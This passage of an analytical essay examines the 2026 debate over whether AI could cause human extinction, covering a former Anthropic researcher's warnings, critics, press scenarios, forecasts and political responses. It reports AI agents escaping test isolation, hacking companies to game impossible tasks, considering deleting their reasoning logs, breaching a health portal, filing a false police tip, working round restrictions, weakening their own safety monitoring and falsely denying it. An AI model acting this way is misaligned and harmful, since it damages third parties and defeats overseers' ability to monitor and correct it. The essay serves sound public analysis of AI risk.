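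The thread drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, though NDTV described a three-year stint there. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure of the race would do later. He therefore based his charge that neither company was acting responsibly on his view of the race rather than on misconduct he had witnessed.

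He did describe the mood inside the company. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* collects his interviews. He told *Wired* that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity", and *The Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. But he also told Anderson Cooper on CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, because the worst they could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure.

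### Asked for specifics

On 10 September Scott Detrow, a host on the American public radio network NPR, told Coxon that many people were struggling to grasp the specifics, and asked what the threat could look like in several years. Coxon answered that a future system could, "if it wanted to", hack into any device on the planet, do biology far beyond what today's scientists can, and control every robot in the world at once (*Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue*, NPR, 2026). He conceded that it all sounded like science fiction.

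The phrase "if it wanted to" leaves out the step that critics such as Thorstad dispute most. Detrow then asked what Coxon had already seen that worried him. Coxon described the July break-in at Hugging Face, saying that OpenAI's agents had hacked the company's systems because they thought it might help with their task. He added that not wanting to be turned off was "quite a natural desire" for an advanced system, which is instrumental convergence in everyday words. He didn't explain how hacking, biology or robots would lead to everyone's death.

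Coxon was more willing than earlier campaigners to use familiar stories. Tegmark had complained a decade before that pictures of armed robots misled people, but Coxon said in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *The Terminator*. He also compared superintelligence to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*, which each company thinks it must carry because it trusts nobody else to. The ring comparison explains well why a company might build something it fears. The *Terminator* comparison explains much less, and so does his other example on CBS, an AI that refuses to turn on a light bulb.

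The science writer Philip Ball (2026) objects in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that when CNN asked for the scenario that could lead to extinction, Coxon offered the OpenAI hack, and nobody asked whether that was all he had. Ball is right that the hack is not a scenario for extinction, but it is evidence for an earlier step in such a scenario, that a system may do something harmful that nobody asked for.

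Coxon partly agreed with his critics. He wrote on X that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity, and that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". *AI 2027* contains one, but it takes hours to read and includes many steps that a sceptic could reject, while Coxon had a few minutes of airtime.

### "How, exactly?"

In a story that Scripps News also ran, CNN's reporters asked how software could kill 8.3 billion people in a decade. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said that scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so a much smarter system could trick someone into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares suggested that an AI system might make its own organisms in an automated laboratory.

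Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compared making such a virus to building a Lego model without instructions, because the sequence, temperature and order all have to be right and one misplaced piece ruins the whole. He also pointed out that the blueprints for chemical weapons are on the internet, but the weapons are rare because laws and police control the supplies.

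Xing's second point is a stronger objection to the case of a criminal with a blueprint than to Larsen's scenario, in which the tricked person already works in a licensed laboratory and can order the supplies. His first point applies to both, as does RAND's point that a pathogen would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

CNN consulted Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, about nuclear weapons. She said that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Her example was Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, which had to get in on a USB drive. The example also shows how this barrier can fail, because a person can carry the drive inside, and persuading people is one of the abilities that RAND thought an AI system would need.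 But damaging centrifuges is much easier than launching missiles. CNN also wrote that nuclear weapons are generally understood to be capable of killing all human life, a view RAND's researchers had rejected.

Soares thought these questions missed the point. He was worried about an AI "that can start from almost nothing and wind up with its own nukes" or something more advanced, by methods nobody could foresee. Xing called this kind of appeal to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving". He said it was fine for a debate, but lawmakers need a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. Nobody can supply that for an event that has never happened, but people can for single steps, such as whether a model gives useful help to someone making a virus.

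The Associated Press answered the same question on 23 September with four scenarios: nuclear winter, bioweapons, runaway AI and an AI takeover of the internet. CityNews ran the story as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). For the nuclear and biological scenarios, the reporters wrote mostly about people using AI to attack other people. They conceded that an internet takeover might not end humanity. The runaway AI scenario is the only one in which AI acts by itself and kills everyone, and it relied on Bostrom's paperclip factory, which was never meant to describe how the killing would happen. Gulf News ran the same story without headings as *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, so readers had to work out where one scenario ended and the next began.

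The warning of an internet takeover came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who published an essay on 12 September calling on AI companies and governments to slow down together. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) summarises the essay as claiming that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. According to the Associated Press, Amodei described a swarm of agents that might control a botnet, a network of computers infected with malicious software, and do billions of dollars of damage. Because the warning includes a timeframe, an ability and a type of system, people will be able to check it by September 2027. Some experts told the agency's reporters that the internet is too fragmented for anyone to take over all of it.

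In answers to readers first published on 18 September, two *MIT Technology Review* journalists disagreed about whether AI might cause human extinction (Japanese edition, *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？*, 2026). Grace Huckins thought extinction unlikely but took it seriously, because the people who had warned of it for years had been uncomfortably accurate about AI's abilities and how hard it is to align. Will Douglas Heaven thought AI might well kill some people, but he considered scenarios in which it kills everyone to be apocalyptic science fiction.

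Huckins also described one of the month's clearest mechanisms for catastrophe, which doesn't require an AI with aims of its own. In the longer Turkish version, Halk TV's *Yapay zekâ gerçekten hepimizi mahvedebilir mi?*, she asked readers to imagine Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, with a tool that could design a pathogen deadlier than Ebola and more contagious than measles. The cult would need only one weapon that worked, while defenders would have to prepare for every possible one.

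Some columnists asked a chatbot how AI would kill people. For the *Chicago Sun-Times* column *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, Steinberg asked Google's Gemini, which listed the paperclip maximiser and instrumental convergence, and said that an AI "neutralizes the obstacle" if people get in its way. Steinberg replied, "Again, how?" In *The American Conservative*'s *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a writer who had lived through warnings about nuclear war and climate change found the chatbot's ideas "scarily plausible". One example in that column, another version of the monkey's paw, is an AI that is told to stop humans from making war and does so by eliminating humans.

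Here is this reference's own reading of four of these pieces, using the five questions.

| Question | Coxon's thread and Hubinger's reply | Associated Press list | CNN story | *MIT Technology Review* answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which system? | A self-improving superintelligence that doesn't exist yet | Present models, agent swarms and a hypothetical superintelligence | A future superintelligence, perhaps with robots | Present drones and agents, and a stronger future AI |
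| What abilities? | Hacking anything, transforming any field, gaining power | Designing pathogens, hacking, pursuing a goal without limit | Tricking a scientist, running a laboratory, building robots | Designing a pathogen, preventing shutdown |
| What steps to harm? | None | Partial steps for attacks that people carry out | Sketches of a plague and a robot takeover, with objections | A cult orders a pathogen, or an AI removes people who could stop it |
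| What evidence? | Colleagues' beliefs, recent progress and the Hugging Face attack | RAND's study and a request that Anthropic blocked | Anthropic's report on misuse and OpenAI's new cases | The Hugging Face attack and the warners' past accuracy |
| What probability? | Over 10 per cent in ten years, with no basis given | None | Hubinger's figure | "Unlikely" from one writer, "no" from the other |

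The journalists' answers are more detailed than the warning that prompted them, but their most detailed scenarios are about people misusing AI, which was not what Coxon and Hubinger feared most.

### One study in two newspapers

Both sides cited RAND's 2025 study of whether AI could kill everyone. An Associated Press report in *Gulf News* said that strict safeguards prevent AI "at present" from causing the use of nuclear weapons, that this could change if armed forces connected AI to their decisions, and that AI might transform the design of pathogens. A week later, the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) said that RAND's researchers had acknowledged that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out" but thought they probably should be. The column added that all three threats in the study require human action.

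Both summaries omit important findings. The Associated Press didn't mention RAND's conclusion that even a war using every warhead would leave survivors, which is more relevant to a list of extinction scenarios than whether AI could start the war. It also left out greenhouse gases, the method that worried RAND's team most. The *Los Angeles Times* mentioned manipulation of the climate but not that RAND had called it a true extinction threat, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that RAND's researchers wanted to rule such threats out.

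Michael Vermeer, who worked on the study, had become more critical of the forecasts by September 2026. The column quotes him as saying that predictions of extinction look like quantitative forecasts but are "better understood as prophecies", because each depends on untestable assumptions. This criticism applies to numbers such as Hubinger's, and it is compatible with RAND's finding that a few routes to extinction are physically possible.

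### What the agents had done

Coxon's evidence was much more specific than his scenario. In July, OpenAI was testing hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* reports that they found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into both Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they were hacking to get a good test result. Coxon said they also considered wiping the records of their own reasoning to hide their cheating.

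This resembles OpenAI's circling race boat, except that the agents damaged somebody else in earning a better score. The agents could hack, they pursued an aim their developers did not intend, and the people in charge failed to notice. These facts bear on several steps in the usual argument about catastrophic AI risk, but they provide no evidence about the step from a data breach to mass death.

Other cases became public over the following weeks, often long after they happened.

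| Incident | When it happened | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July | Public by August, when Engagious described it to its focus groups |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare data portal | June | The Australian government learned in September |
| Other misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents | Mostly May and June | Six new cases reported on 17 September, 19 cases in all by 16 October |
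| Claude Haiku 4.5 submits a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders | July | Public in October |

Coxon appeared in PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) on the same day that OpenAI's six newly disclosed cases made the news. In one case, an unreleased model had instructed itself to "disregard its normal constraints".

The Medicare breach shows how an event with minor effects can still be alarming. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the Australian prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (*Fortune*, October 2026) reported that Philadelphia's police used a similar word about a harmless false tip that had been marked as spam. They objected to the two-month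 delay in detecting and reporting it.

The tip was one of the cases Anthropic disclosed on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

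OpenAI's most worrying disclosure, on 20 October, was that agents in two recent cases had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them had then falsely denied it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI thought the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The usual argument for a catastrophe includes the claim that AI systems will resist correction, which had rested mainly on theory and contrived tests such as Anthropic's blackmail scenario. These two cases are better evidence because nobody had set out to provoke them. They still don't establish that the agents were trying to avoid correction, since an agent might remove a monitor because it was in the way.

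Coxon therefore had less public evidence on 8 September than he would have had six weeks later. The new cases supported his claim that agents sometimes do harmful things without being told to, but added no support for his date for extinction.

### "Gone rogue"

Journalists said the Hugging Face agents had "gone rogue", and Coxon said they had behaved "in a completely rogue manner" and acted of their own accord. Melanie Mitchell, who had earlier corrected the TaskRabbit story, objected to all the talk of rogue agents that escape from cages and scheme in swarms. She blamed the people who had failed to build a safe test. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet.

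The *Los Angeles Times* wrote that OpenAI had disabled the guardrails to see what would happen, and "Now they know." This combines a deliberate choice, turning off the safeguards, with a mistake, leaving the route open. The distinction matters because turning off the safeguards on a sealed network would not have harmed Hugging Face.

Other critics looked at how companies described themselves. Ball reports that an account OpenAI commissioned from an independent agency described agents with "workstreams", "coordinators" and "recruiters". The linguist Brigitte Nerlich noted that the account did not similarly describe the corporations as investigators with norms and ethics of their own. In NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026), the technology scholar Thomas Dekeyser makes the related point that the company itself produces the conditions in which an agent goes rogue.

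They are right about responsibility, and "rogue" is a poor word because it suggests a rebel with a will. But the *Los Angeles Times* goes too far in claiming that AI does nothing entirely on its own and that the agents were still under their handlers' control. Every industrial accident traces back to human decisions, so finding human decisions behind an accident doesn't show whether the machine was safe. Mitchell's own account, as Ball gives it, is more careful, saying that the operators could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been paying attention.

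OpenAI had the power to stop its agents but did not know there was anything to stop, a problem Norbert Wiener compared to ataxia in 1960. Better monitoring would fix this whether or not the agents wanted anything.

### Whose story is it?

In October, Ball argued more broadly in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on the public by exploiting a long history of tales about intelligent machines and a habit of deferring to technologists. He was dismayed that so few journalists had examined where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* replied only "Wow. Oh my god." when Geoffrey Hinton said on the programme on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

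The story came from outside the industry. Butler was a sheep farmer, Wiener was a professor, and Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford when he wrote *Superintelligence*. Ball's argument is stronger as a complaint about who gets attention. The warnings were old, as he points out, and they became news because the speakers worked at an AI company. But by the time his article appeared, CNN, the Associated Press and others had asked how extinction would happen and quoted several sceptics. One of them, the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, sits on a council that advises OpenAI on risk. He called the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and thought AI companies liked them because they help with recruitment.

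A more cynical version of the charge is that predicting doom is good for business. Dekeyser told NPR that the story benefits companies seeking immense investment, and NPR's presenter disclosed that Anthropic gives money to the network. The *Los Angeles Times* called it "doom-bragging", citing a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing that warned of "existential risks to humanity" and reported an operating loss of more than $8 billion on $4.6 billion of revenue. The columnist also suggested that it is simply prudent to acknowledge fears the chief executive has already voiced. That explanation is probably right, because prospectuses list risks partly to protect companies from lawsuits.

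Coxon gave up shares by leaving when he did, so he had little to gain from raising Anthropic's value. Huckins thought it would be disastrous marketing to tell the public that an already unpopular product might kill their families. She thought the simplest explanation for the warnings was that the idea had been common in San Francisco for years and company leaders believed it. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* adds that the warnings had prompted calls for hearings and pauses, which threatened the companies' revenue and stock-market plans. It also notes that whistleblowers can build good careers from podcasts, books and lobbying.

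Ball himself accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. Sincere people can still be wrong, and a company can profit from a warning its staff believe, so arguing about motives does little to settle whether AI is dangerous. Amodei gave a better answer in November 2025, when an interviewer raised the charge in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. He said some of his claims "just can be verified now", while others would depend on the future.

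### Prophecies and scores

Khlaaf told CNN that scientific claims must be falsifiable, so that people can prove or disprove them, "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". The Big Technology article called the risk "completely unquantifiable" and said a percentage only made guesswork look like mathematics. Ball said Hubinger's number seemed "plucked out of thin air".

Hubinger's estimate is nearly impossible to test by waiting, because nobody would be left to check it if humanity died out, and survival would be only weak evidence against it. Suppose an observer finds his 10 per cent and a sceptic's 0.1 per cent equally credible. Humanity's survival to 2036 has a 90 per cent chance under Hubinger's estimate and a 99.9 per cent chance under the sceptic's. If humanity is still here then, the observer should favour the sceptic by only about 53 to 47.

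People can test the steps that lead to such an estimate, however, and Benjamin Todd tried to test one. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI risk, so he is not a neutral judge. In *AI wasn't overhyped* he scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most, AI experts did better but still guessed too low, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself predicted that models would solve 32 per cent of the difficult mathematics problems in the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September.

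A subheading in Ball's September article said that most predictions by people who work in AI had been wrong, and that working in the industry made them less reliable. Todd's scores suggest the opposite for abilities and revenue over these 18 months. They are also a reason to put less trust in what the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, most of whom were superforecasters, said about how quickly AI will change the world.

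Todd's scores are not a reason to accept Hubinger's number, because they cover predictions about what AI can do and how much money it earns, which is only the first step in the argument. No comparable record exists for predictions about whether a superintelligence would have dangerous aims or whether people could stop it. Someone who correctly predicted a high score on a mathematics test may have no special insight into either question.

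Critics also repeated the claim that talk of extinction hides harms AI does now. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, pointed to data centres and AI weapons. Ball listed fraud, sexual images of children and deepfakes, and cited the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who called existential claims a convenient smokescreen. The Zurich experiments had found little sign that such claims distract readers from present harms. In September the two kinds of harm became harder to separate, because a breach of a health portal is a present harm and also evidence about whether people can control AI agents.

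### What politicians said about mechanism

Many politicians reacted first to who was giving the warning. Senator Bernie Sanders told *Newsnight* that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves were saying this. Appeals to authority of this kind had failed to move conservatives in Engagious' July focus groups. According to Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian account of a *New York Times* essay, former president Barack Obama asked for red lines around truly autonomous agents that can improve themselves. Obama at least named a type of system and an ability.

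President Donald Trump took the opposite side from Sanders but also didn't discuss how AI could cause a catastrophe. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). The word implies that the people giving warnings are dishonest, but it doesn't identify a flaw in their argument. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He had moved from denying the danger to warning of one himself, but he didn't explain what the bad elements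 were.

His administration had meanwhile signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, a set of voluntary safety commitments agreed with the companies. Under the deadlines that followed, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026), minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. As with California's SB 1047, the deadline for hiring auditors falls before the standards are due.

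The accord's title also doesn't show that Washington had accepted Hubinger's argument. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The administration's term therefore includes systems as simple as spam filters, while Hubinger used the word only for the kind of system he thought might kill everyone.

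The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closest to describing a mechanism. In a speech on 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. This is Good's intelligence explosion and the step that worried Hubinger. Burnham did not say what would happen to people if they lost control.

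He proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He planned to pursue it during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Its disclosure clause is the easiest to connect to a known failure, because Australia's government had gone about three months without knowing that an AI agent had broken into its health data.
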